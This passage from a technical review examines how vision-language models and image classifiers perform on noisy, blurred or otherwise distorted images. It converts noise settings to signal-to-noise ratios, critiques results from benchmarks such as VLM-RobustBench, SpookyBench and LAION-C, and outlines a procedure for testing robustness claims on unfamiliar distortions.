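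The settings can be converted to SNRs for an image with an average brightness of 0.5 and a contrast of 0.27. Gaussian noise has a power of σ². Speckle noise has a power of *c*² times the mean squared brightness, or 0.323*c*². Salt-and-pepper noise that replaces a fraction *p* of the pixels has a power of 0.323*p*. For shot noise with scale λ, the power is the average brightness divided by λ, so the strongest setting, λ = 5, gives

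$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{contrast}}=\frac{0.27^2}{0.5/5}=0.73,\quad\text{or }-1.4\text{ dB}.$$

The table shows the contrast SNR before clipping, which would change these values only slightly.

| Noise and settings | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, sigma 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.10 | 22.6 dB | 13.1 dB | 8.6 dB |
| Speckle, sigma 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 19.6 dB | 10.0 dB | 5.6 dB |
| Salt-and-pepper, 1 / 4 / 8 percent | 13.5 dB | 7.5 dB | 4.5 dB |
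| Shot, scale 25 / 10 / 5 | 5.6 dB | 1.6 dB | −1.4 dB |

Only the strongest shot noise has more power than the image's contrast. "High" Gaussian noise has about a seventh of that power, and "high" speckle noise is no stronger than "low" shot noise. Saxena and colleagues conclude that VLMs often handle even severe noise well. Their results support this for moderate noise, but the study includes very little extreme noise.

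Shot noise had these effects on MMBench:

| Family | Drop at 5.6 dB | Drop at 1.6 dB | Drop at −1.4 dB | Visual gain lost at −1.4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2.5 points | 8.4 points | 12.9 points | 29% |
| InternVL3.5 | 3.3 points | 6.0 points | 12.4 points | 27% |
| Molmo2 | not reported | not reported | 5.6 points | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.6 points | 2.2 points | 5.1 points | 11% |

The gap between the top two and bottom two model families is too large to be sampling error. Its cause is unclear, because the families differ in their encoders, training data and image sizes. The noise is also added before each model resizes the image, so the encoders may receive different levels of noise.

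The drops in accuracy were still growing at the strongest noise setting. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 both lost more accuracy over the last 3 dB than over the 4 dB before them. No model family had lost half of its visual gain, so the thresholds lie below −1.4 dB, but these results cannot show where.

On MMMU-Pro, where the images add little to accuracy, noise is rarely among the most harmful distortions.

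### Why resizing and glass blur look worse than noise

The largest drops in the benchmark come from a distortion called "upsample", which enlarges the image by a factor of up to 6. At the strongest setting, it lowers MMBench scores by 26 to 34 points, about two-thirds of the average visual gain. Saxena and colleagues attribute the drops to artefacts from interpolation, the calculation of new pixels from neighbouring ones, and describe VLMs as "semantically strong but spatially fragile".

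Interpolation alone is unlikely to explain the 30-point drop from enlarging pictures. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, while shrinking it to 15 percent of its width and height discards about 98 percent of the pixels but lowers the score by only 5 to 10 points. The program may crop the enlarged picture back to its original size. At a factor of 6, this would leave only a thirty-sixth of the scene and make many questions impossible to answer. The 30-point drop would then reflect missing content and could not be compared with the effect of noise.

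Glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, lowers scores more at its low setting than at its high one. The low setting lowers them by 8.1 points on average, more than most distortions do at their high setting. The only value that changes between the two settings is the amount of smoothing. If the swapping stays the same, more smoothing removes some of the pixel-level disorder, so the low setting may be harsher for a model even if it looks milder to a person.

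### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models were only slightly more robust. On MMBench, the average drop was smaller with a tenfold increase in parameters, by 0.4 points for Qwen3-VL, 1.4 for InternVL3.5 and 1.0 for Molmo2. Each of these trends is based on two or three models and averages over all the distortions. For strong shot noise alone, InternVL3.5 showed no clear trend with size, as the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost about 12.7, 13.7 and 10.8 points.

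On MMMU-Pro, larger Qwen3-VL models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, though their vision isn't necessarily worse. The images add 7 points to the smallest model's accuracy and 17 points to the largest's, so the largest can lose more accuracy.

Saxena and colleagues also asked two Qwen3-VL models to reason step by step and tested "Thinking" versions, which the developer trained to reason at length. The table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over all 133 distorted settings, calculated from the reported drops.

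| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | MMBench, distorted | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answer | 88.4% | 86.5% | 31.5% | 32.0% |
| 4B, step by step | 86.9% | 84.4% | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| 4B, Thinking | 89.3% | 87.5% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| 8B, direct answer | 90.2% | 87.7% | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| 8B, step by step | 89.6% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 38.9% |
| 8B, Thinking | 91.1% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 46.2% |

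Reasoning usually makes the drop in accuracy larger, especially on MMMU-Pro. But the Thinking models still answer the most questions correctly on distorted images, because they are more accurate on undistorted ones. Ranking models by accuracy drop would therefore often favour those that answer directly, even though the Thinking models are better for a user who needs correct answers.

### Reading text, answering about scenes and writing captions

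VLM-RobustBench uses multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing. Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) used questions with short free answers in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*. They tested one model, LLaVA 1.5, on images from two question sets, TextVQA and GQA, and applied 19 distortions at the five ImageNet-C levels. TextVQA's questions are about writing in a picture, such as the year on a calendar, and GQA's are about objects and their positions.

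On clean images, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy was 57.5 percent on TextVQA and 62.5 percent on GQA. At level 5, where Gaussian noise has a contrast SNR of about −3 dB, it scored about 53 percent on TextVQA and just under 50 percent on GQA. Surprisingly, it lost only about 4 points on reading text, which depends on fine detail, but about 12 on questions about scenes. Image size may be part of the reason. LLaVA 1.5 shrinks its input to 336 pixels per side, and TextVQA photographs are typically about twice as wide as those in GQA. If the noise was added before the shrinking, averaging would have weakened it by about 6 dB more in TextVQA.

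Usama and colleagues found that speckle noise did the least damage. They argue that this is because transformers rely on coarse structure, which speckle preserves. However, speckle, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise all vary independently from pixel to pixel in ImageNet-C, so they disturb coarse structure in much the same way. The four types also differ in power at the same level, so any ranking of them is uncertain. Without a no-image baseline, it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy came from the pictures.

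In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025) had eight models write captions for photographs. They added Gaussian noise with a sigma from 0.1 to 1.0 on the 0–1 scale, so the strongest setting has a contrast SNR of about −11 dB before clipping, far into the extreme range. They measured how close each caption was in meaning to human captions, using cosine similarity between sentence embeddings.

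For BLIP-2, an older captioning model, this similarity fell from 0.65 on clean photographs to 0.47 at the high noise level. Two captions of unrelated photographs can also have a similarity well above zero, so 0.47 is not necessarily good performance in extreme noise. Scoring a caption written for pure noise, or for a different photograph, would have provided the missing baseline. The results table also lists only one model for each noise level (SmolVLM for low, SmolVLM2 for medium and BLIP-2 for high), so readers can't plot how any model's similarity changes across the three levels.

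Strong blur does more harm than strong noise in both the captioning and TextVQA results. This is plausible because averaging can recover part of a noisy image, but blur has already removed the fine detail.

The evidence on JPEG compression conflicts. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli list it among the most harmful distortions and report a similarity of 0.228 for strong compression, but their results table has no row for it. In VLM-RobustBench, compression at quality 20 out of 100 lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 by less than one point. The compression levels or tasks may differ enough to explain the conflict, but the VLM-RobustBench result is better documented.

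### Relations between objects

A noisy image may clearly show a person and a bicycle, but not whether the person is riding it. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on such relations, using impulse noise at level 2. In ImageNet-C, this level replaces 6 percent of the values, which gives a contrast SNR of about 6 dB. The table shows accuracy on the Reefknot question set, which separates questions about position from questions about actions.

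| Questions | Clean | Impulse noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, multiple choice | 74.1% | 64.8% | 9.3 points |
| Position, yes/no | 72.0% | 69.4% | 2.7 points |
| Actions, multiple choice | 95.4% | 91.9% | 3.5 points |
| Actions, yes/no | 80.6% | 76.1% | 4.5 points |

The drop of 9.3 points is large for such mild noise. It corresponds to 36 answers, since the percentages fit a set of 386 questions. Blur, coarse pixels and a change in colour saturation each lowered the same score by 10 to 12 points, although saturation should hardly affect a model's ability to tell whether one object is to the left of another. Some of the drop may therefore come from a difference between the clean and distorted runs that is unrelated to the images. A second clean run would show how much.

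Shin and colleagues also report that impulse noise lowered GPT-5.1's score by 9.48 points on a second question set, R-Bench, but this appears to be a calculation error. The model scored 80.15 percent on the clean R-Bench images and 80.35 percent on the noisy ones, so the noise made practically no difference. The reported drop is the difference between the noisy R-Bench score and the model's clean score on a third set, MMRel, which was 89.83 percent. On MMRel, the drop was 2.5 points. Results on the three sets show that mild noise can cause errors about relations, but not that it generally causes many. Describing the noise in the prompt and denoising the images both had limited effects.

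### What models do when little signal remains

In Lan and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did little better than chance on yes/no questions about objects when the image was a mixture of 75 percent noise and 25 percent photograph. That mixture has an SNR of about −9.5 dB if the noise and the photograph had the same contrast before mixing. People still recognised many objects at a similar SNR, but the tasks and pictures differ too much for a direct comparison.

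A model shown a very noisy image can decline to answer, guess from the wording of the question, or describe something that isn't there. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers when the image has no content. Across 500 groups of questions, it answered for 74 percent of pure-noise images, 73 percent of black or white ones and 75 percent of grey ones. These differences are within sampling error, so the model was no more likely to decline when shown noise than when shown a blank image.

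The same test also replaced each image with an unrelated one. The model answered 79 percent of the time when the replacement was of a similar kind and 71 percent when it was of a different kind. When a similar image replaced the right one, the model switched from answering to declining in only 1 percent of groups, but its answer changed in 87 percent. The 87 percent is probably too high, because a change of wording counts as a different answer. Still, the image seems to affect the content of the answer much more than whether the model gives one.

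A version trained to decline did so far more often after the swap, switching from answering to declining in 56 percent of groups. But in 27 percent of groups it declined with both the right image and the replacement, so it also withheld some useful answers.

Researchers use the term "mirages" for confident, often correct answers that a model gives about an image it was not shown. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that the same process may operate when an image is present. If so, some correct answers about noisy images, and even clean ones, depend little on the image.

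Larger or newer models can also answer questions about images they have not been given. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), researchers sent several models questions about images without attaching any. One question asked which of four things was visible: a purple and white striped wall, a person's arm, a purple triangle or a building. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wall, and GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, chose the arm. A Qwen model answered "Red and white striped wall", which was not an option. These are single answers to a prompt that asked for one phrase and offered no way to decline, so they show that the behaviour exists but don't show how common it is.

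Models can also repeat invented content after the noise is gone. *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on video sequences with motion blur, sensor noise and compression. In one illustration, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in a degraded frame and repeats the mistake when the picture is clear again. GPT-4o corrected 78.5 percent of its early errors, compared with 41.2 percent for a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters. Errors may persist because the model's wrong answer remains in the text it receives with the next frame. Asking about the clear frame in a new conversation would test this.

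The reported "hallucination rates" from this study need care. The rate for the LLaVA model rose from 16.9 percent on clean sequences to 27.5 percent on degraded ones, but the formula counts every invalid response, not just invented objects. The test program also adjusts the degradation to each model's performance:

$$\lambda_t=\alpha\,P_{t-1}+\beta\,H_{t-1},$$

where *P* is the model's accuracy on the previous frame, *H* is its hallucination rate, and α and β are fixed weights. Two models can therefore face different amounts of noise, and their rates are not a comparison at equal SNR.

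### Recognising that an image is degraded

A model must detect that an image is poor to decline to answer for the right reason. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on the related skill of identifying a distortion's type and strength. It applied 27 distortions at five strengths to 100 photographs, and models had to choose the correct type and strength from four options for each of the 13,500 resulting images. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9 percent of the time. Three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2 percent on a subset, and their majority vote reached 65.7 percent.

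Models averaged 66 percent accuracy on impulse noise, which was among the easiest distortions. Artefacts left by denoising were the hardest, with accuracy below 27 percent, close to guessing. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose steadily from 38.4 percent at the mildest distortion level to 72.9 percent at the strongest. Models that reasoned before answering did worse than their ordinary versions in four of five comparisons, although they did better on MMMU-Pro.

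Models that score near 60 percent may still notice the distortion. One wrong option always names the correct type with a different strength, so a model that recognises every type but cannot judge strength would guess between two options and score 50 percent. Separate scores for type and strength would be more informative.

A model could also usually work out the answer from the options alone. One wrong option has the correct type of distortion but a different strength, another has the correct strength but a different type, and the third differs in both. The correct option is therefore almost always the only one that shares its type with one alternative and its strength with another. For example, if the options are mild Gaussian blur, moderate lens blur, moderate Gaussian blur and very strong JPEG compression, the answer must be moderate Gaussian blur. The modest scores suggest that most models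 don't use this pattern, but confirming this would require testing them without the images.

DistortBench tests whether a model can recognise noise when the question asks about it, but not whether the model takes noise into account when the question is about something else.

### Detecting faint patterns

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested eight open models on faint random textures against a plain grey background. Each texture contained detail of a particular size, from coarse blotches to fine grain. The models answered 25 versions of a question about whether they saw a pattern, and the researchers estimated the lowest contrast each model could detect.

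No model matched human vision in both overall sensitivity and how sensitivity changed with the size of the detail. Most were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. The correlation with the human sensitivity curve ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for its smaller 3B version, so greater size did not bring the models closer to human vision.

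The wording changed the results considerably, most of all for InternVL2.5. LLaVA 1.5 was the most consistent, but consistency does not prove good vision, because a model that answers "yes" to every question is also perfectly consistent.

In a further experiment, the researchers added random noise of equal power to photographs of ten kinds of objects, using one grain size at a time. Two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy when the noise had the grain size they detected best. The models lost less accuracy when the researchers instead removed detail of a given size from the photographs, although the average change per pixel was the same. The SNR alone therefore cannot predict the loss of accuracy, and a tester who uses only independent pixel noise may miss the kind that harms a model most.

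### When only motion carries the content

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, created videos in which every single frame looks like noise, but people can see a word or an object once the video plays. Their test, SpookyBench, has 451 such videos. Most of them use two random patterns of black and white dots, *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub>, that move in opposite directions at speed *v*:

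$$F_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}N_1(x,\;y+vt)&\text{inside the shape}\\N_2(x,\;y-vt)&\text{outside the shape.}\end{cases}$$

*F*<sub>*t*</sub> is the frame at time *t*. Dots that leave one edge return at the opposite one. The inside and outside of the shape look the same in a still frame, but when the dots move, people group those that move together and see the shape.

Six people identified 98 percent of the contents on average. Every model scored 0 percent, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, and instructions to reason step by step did not help. Two older models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, still scored 0 percent after training on 400 of the videos.

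People also scored 0 percent at one frame per second, but 59 percent at ten and 95 percent at 20, so a model that receives only one frame per second cannot succeed, however good it is. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore tested four models, including GPT-4o, at up to 30 frames per second, and all of them still scored 0 percent. Resizing could be another obstacle. The dots are only one to three pixels wide, so shrinking a frame can average them into grey and erase the pattern that carries the content.

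A conventional program can extract the information. The researchers used a standard method to calculate the motion between frames, then drew the boundaries onto the images so that the shapes were visible in a still image. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0 to 59 percent and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 52 percent. Both models remained below 4 percent on scenes with complex motion, where the calculated outlines were fragmented.

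The SNRs published for these videos, from about −39 to −49 dB, cannot be compared with those for noisy photographs. Each is a measure of motion divided by the variance of brightness in a frame, so its value depends on the brightness scale. If the calculation used the 0–255 scale, switching to 0–1 would raise every value by 48 dB, and −47 dB would become about +1 dB.

SpookyBench also doesn't test whether a model can recover an ordinary scene by combining noisy frames, so a score of 0 percent shows only that the model can't use motion. If the camera and scene are still, averaging 100 frames with independent noise would raise the SNR by 20 dB and make the picture clearer, but averaging the frames of a SpookyBench video would mostly produce uniform grey.

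A later test found a similar weakness without noise. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) covered parts of each video frame so that the full content was visible only across several frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74 to 8 percent, even at 24 frames per second, while people kept 97 percent of their performance. Placing the same covered frames side by side in one image recovered most of the loss for every model, so the main difficulty was combining information over time.

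### Which models the evidence covers

The tests that include the newest models use fairly mild noise, and the most extreme noise appears in tests of older or smaller models.

| Test of still images | Notable models | Strongest noise, contrast SNR before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | about 6 dB |
| Saxena and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3-VL | −1.4 dB |
| Usama and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 | about −3 dB |
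| Lan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma-3-12B | about −9.5 dB |
| Velayuthan and Tavakkoli | BLIP-2 | about −11 dB |

None of these tests includes the leading commercial models of late 2026. GPT-5.4 appears only in DistortBench, whose questions are about the distortion rather than the scene. It is therefore still unknown how accurately the strongest current models answer questions about images at −5 or −10 dB, and how often they decline to answer.

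## Checking a robustness claim on unfamiliar distortions

A network can recognise objects in one kind of noise better than people do, yet perform near chance on another kind that looks much the same. A high score on a single noise type may therefore mean only that the training images contained similar noise. This is hard to rule out for models trained on billions of web images, because few people know which distortions those images contain.

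### One kind of noise in training, another in the test

In the 2018 study by Geirhos, people and networks sorted degraded photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, truck and bottle. The study covered twelve kinds of degradation, including noise, blur and rotation, in 82,880 human trials. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits how long the brain can process it. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed, but worse on the other degradations. In strong uniform noise, one of them answered "bottle" almost every time.

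The uniform noise reached far into the extreme range. The researchers turned the photographs grey, cut their contrast to 30 percent and added a random value between −*w* and *w* to each pixel. Such values have a variance of *w*²/3. A photograph with a contrast of 0.27 keeps 0.081 after the cut, so

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{contrast}}=\frac{0.081^2}{w^2/3}.$$

This gives 2.9 dB at a *w* of 0.1, where people named 75 percent of the objects, and −7.9 dB at 0.35. The two strongest settings, 0.6 and 0.9, give −12.6 and −16.1 dB before clipping.

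The team then trained new networks from scratch on degraded images. Each one beat people on the degradation it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Training on more kinds of degradation did not solve this. Two networks each trained on eight degradations, including one of the two noise types, and did well on all eight. On the other noise type, they got 11 to 14 percent right, compared with 6 percent for guessing and over 70 percent for a network trained on that noise. The specialised network's high score shows that the noisy images still contained enough information to classify them.

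The contrast reduction may explain part of this failure. It leaves every original pixel between 0.35 and 0.65, so a fully black or white pixel must be salt-and-pepper noise. A network can learn to ignore those pixels and use the intact ones between them, but this doesn't help with uniform noise, which alters every pixel. The contrast reduction doesn't explain the failure to transfer from uniform to salt-and-pepper noise, because a network that had learned to average away uniform noise should have had some success with salt-and-pepper noise too.

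Training with milder noise gave a more encouraging result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a trained ImageNet network and trained it further with Gaussian noise on half of the images. They tuned sigma by choosing from nine values based on the levels in ImageNet-C. The network improved on ImageNet-C's noise and also on its blur, weather and compression effects. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used much stronger noise. They also started from a trained network and kept clean images in the training, so the noise level may not be the only reason the results differ. The 2018 result is more relevant to noise near or below 0 dB.

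In a larger follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models, including newer networks, with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models now matched or beat people on most sets, and the number of training images made the biggest difference. For uniform noise, the comparison stops at about −8 dB because Geirhos and colleagues left out every setting at which people scored below 20 percent on average, which removed the two strongest noise levels.

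They also found that a network can do well in noise without training on it. Networks trained with SimCLR, which crops, recolours and blurs its training pictures, were unusually good in uniform noise. Networks trained on ordinary labels did just as well with the same alterations, so the alterations made the difference.

### When training resembles the test

Developers often train models on deliberately altered images, a practice called data augmentation, and leave out the exact distortions they will test on. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that the test distortions may still resemble the training images. One of their networks became much better at recognising objects in motion blur after training on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of each picture. It had never trained on motion blur, but the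 overlaid copies look very similar to it.

To measure such resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of a trained network. For each alteration *t*, they calculated how much it changes the layer's output on average, *f*(*t*). The distance between a set of training alterations *A* and a test distortion *c* is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\overline{f(c)}\right\|,$$

where the bar marks an average over random versions of the distortion. Only the closest training alteration counts. Mintun and colleagues compared 512 combinations of alterations and found that a smaller distance went with fewer errors. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 distortions.

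They chose the minimum because of an experiment in which they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. This matters for web-trained models because a small share of training images similar to the test images was enough to keep the error low.

They then built a second version of ImageNet-C, called ImageNet-C̄, from distortions that are far from the original ones by a related measure. They adjusted its difficulty so that a network with ordinary training makes about as many errors on the new set (57.7 percent) as on the old one (58.1 percent). So if another network loses its advantage on the new set, greater difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. The table shows by how many percentage points each training method reduces the ordinary network's error.

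| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new distortions | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (colour and geometry changes) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple changes) | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment (changes made by a network) | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| Adversarial noise, from Rusak and colleagues | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

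The two methods that train on noise, adversarial noise training and Patch Gaussian, carried over least to new distortions. In adversarial noise training, a second network generates pixel noise designed to cause as many errors as possible. This training cut the error from 69 to 36 percent on a new distortion made of fine dots, but raised it by about 4 points on two cloud-like distortions, brownish noise and plasma noise. Patch Gaussian also raised the error slightly on those two. Training on fine-grained noise seems to help with other fine-grained noise, but not with noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together.

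Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust networks that do not depend mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the new distortions, and the other two did worse by 0.1 and 1.1 points. One of these two had trained on a very large set of web images. If its good ImageNet-C score had come mostly from seeing the same distortions in training, it should have lost more than 1.1 points. However, its web images may also have included some of the new distortions.

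### LAION-C and the argument about web images

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on anything unfamiliar. Such models may do well because noisy, blurred and compressed pictures are common on the web. The researchers therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be very rare there:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of a picture with part of another photograph that has a similar average colour.
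- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways, separates the colours and adds horizontal lines.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens the cells of a 14-by-14 grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.

They applied each distortion at five levels to 273 photographs from each of 16 categories, producing 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models from 2024, on part of the set. Nineteen people classified distorted images in 11,400 trials.

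Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that these distortions are less familiar. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar pictures. They also found that models which score almost alike on ImageNet-C differ widely on LAION-C and often do much worse. Finally, they compared both test sets with the web images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This measure describes the embeddings of each image set by their mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together:

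$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With CLIP embeddings, the distance to the web images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

A low score could also mean that a distortion has destroyed the picture. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 other images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on stickers, and reached 90 to 98 percent on the other four. Most of the images can therefore still be classified, but the fine-tuned model got only 14 percent right at the strongest sticker level. The size of the gain on stickers is also uncertain because the reported accuracies before fine-tuning conflict. The results by level average 45 percent for stickers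 and 12 percent for shapes, but the summary gives 24.6 and 64.4 percent.

### How strong the evidence for unfamiliarity is

The difficulty of LAION-C is weak evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to models, because the researchers set the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. Models would do badly at that level even if the distortion were common on the web. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by making both of their sets equally difficult for an ordinary network.

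FID is also an indirect measure because it compares whole collections, while the mixture experiment suggests that a few similar training images can be enough. Mintun and colleagues found that a distance between averages predicted errors poorly. FID also depends on the encoder. If CLIP's embeddings hardly change under a distortion, the FID will be small whether or not the web images contain that distortion. The distance between the web images and the undistorted photographs would be a useful reference, since the content of the photographs may account for part of the 70 and the 40.

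The search for similar web pictures supports the argument for mild distortion. It does not show that the training images include noise as strong as the picture itself, or that such images improved the models. Photographs with visible grain are common online, but people seldom post and caption pictures whose subject is barely recognisable. Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C is also far from solved, since the large CLIP model tested by Huang and colleagues got only 30.6 percent right at the highest noise level.

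Some distortions in LAION-C may also be familiar to some models. Some encoders learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, which resembles recognising an object behind stickers. Among the 16 encoders with detailed results, the four trained this way scored highest on stickers, at 35 to 53 percent, while none of the other 12 passed 25 percent. The benefit did not extend to every kind of covering, as two of the four scored close to chance on geometric shapes.

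For very noisy images, LAION-C's main limitation is that none of its six distortions is random pixel noise. They test whether a model can cope with covered, displaced or recoloured parts, while strong pixel noise tests whether it can combine many unreliable pixel values. A good LAION-C score is evidence of flexibility but cannot replace a noise test. LAION-C and ImageNet-C also rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83 percent of model pairs come in the same order on both.

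### Retraining without the similar images

A more direct way to test familiarity is to remove the training images that resemble the test images and retrain the model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for changes of style in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP recognises sketches well, and its training images from the web include many sketches. For each test sketch, they removed every web image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet's training set was. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images.

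CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14 percent. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) addressed a gap in this result. The 2023 team had removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left in sketches of many other things. Removing the close matches for six test sets at once lowered the share of drawings, paintings and similar renditions in the training set only from 14 percent to about 12 percent. The 2024 team trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and selected 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. CLIP trained only on these did clearly worse on renditions. The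 researchers conclude that training images in the same style as the test images explain a significant part of CLIP's success.

Neither study tested noise, but the same method would work for it, and an image's noise level is easier to define than its style. Researchers could estimate the noise level of every training image, remove all images above some level, and retrain CLIP. They could then compare this model with a second CLIP model trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. If the two did equally well at −5 dB, CLIP's tolerance of noise could not depend on noisy training images.

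### Comparing models with people

People are a useful reference because they recognise objects under many distortions they have never seen. The table shows the LAION-C results, averaged over all five levels. "Best model" is the highest score among the 16 encoders and two vision-language models with detailed results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
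| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Each person saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 images for each, so about six people contributed to each row. The standard error of one person's score is nearly 3 points, so the differences between the best person and the best model in the first three rows are within sampling error. In the last three rows, the model leads by 18 to 41 points, far beyond sampling error. Li and colleagues suspect that models use background details that people ignore, since the strongest stickers cover about 92 percent of the object.

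Equal accuracy does not mean that people and models fail on the same images. Error consistency measures whether they do. Let *p*<sub>o</sub> be the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

$$p_e=ab+(1-a)(1-b),$$

and the error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A κ of 1 means that a person and a model make errors on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce. Suppose both are right 95 percent of the time but never fail on the same image. They agree on 90 percent of the images, but chance alone would give 90.5 percent, so κ is slightly below zero.

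CLIP made the most human-like errors of any model in the 2021 study, with an average κ of 0.28. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on sketches and silhouettes, but not in uniform noise, where the more robust models apparently achieved their robustness differently from humans. On LAION-C, κ ranged from about 0 to 0.4.

A low κ between a model and people is hard to interpret when their accuracies differ. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model is right 98.6 percent of the time and people 53.1 percent. Even if the model failed only on images that people also get wrong, κ could not exceed 0.03. LAION-C also has no κ between two people for comparison, because each person saw different images. Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to several people so they could calculate this κ.

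Error consistency (κ) is also useful for comparing two models. On sketches, κ was 0.74 for two networks of different design that were both trained on ImageNet, and 0.44 for two networks of the same design trained on different images. If several models trained on similar data all pass a noise test, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because their training data may cover the same cases.

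### A procedure for checking a claim

A claim such as "this model is robust to noise" usually rests on one noise type, one range of levels, one order of processing and one set of images. The tester first repeats that test, then changes these four settings one at a time, restoring each one before changing the next. If two settings change together and accuracy falls, the tester can't tell which change caused the drop.

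The test also needs a reference model, ideally the same model without the treatment that is supposed to make it robust. Otherwise a harder test would look like a failure to generalise. If *A* is the accuracy of the model under test and *B* that of the reference, the share of the gain that carries over is

$$T=\frac{A_{\text{new}}-B_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{original}}-B_{\text{original}}}.$$

The last column of the ImageNet-C̄ table uses this calculation. The result is meaningful only if the original gain is well above its sampling error and neither model is near its ceiling or at chance.

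The noise type is the first thing to change because it caused the clearest failures. The new noise should have the same contrast SNR as the original, measured at the model's input. If the original was Gaussian, good choices are salt-and-pepper noise, which leaves some pixels intact, and cloud-like noise, which is hard to average out. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping some distortions out of development entirely, just as developers keep test images out of training. A developer who adjusts a model after seeing its results on one noise type needs a different type for the final test, because the first is no longer unfamiliar.

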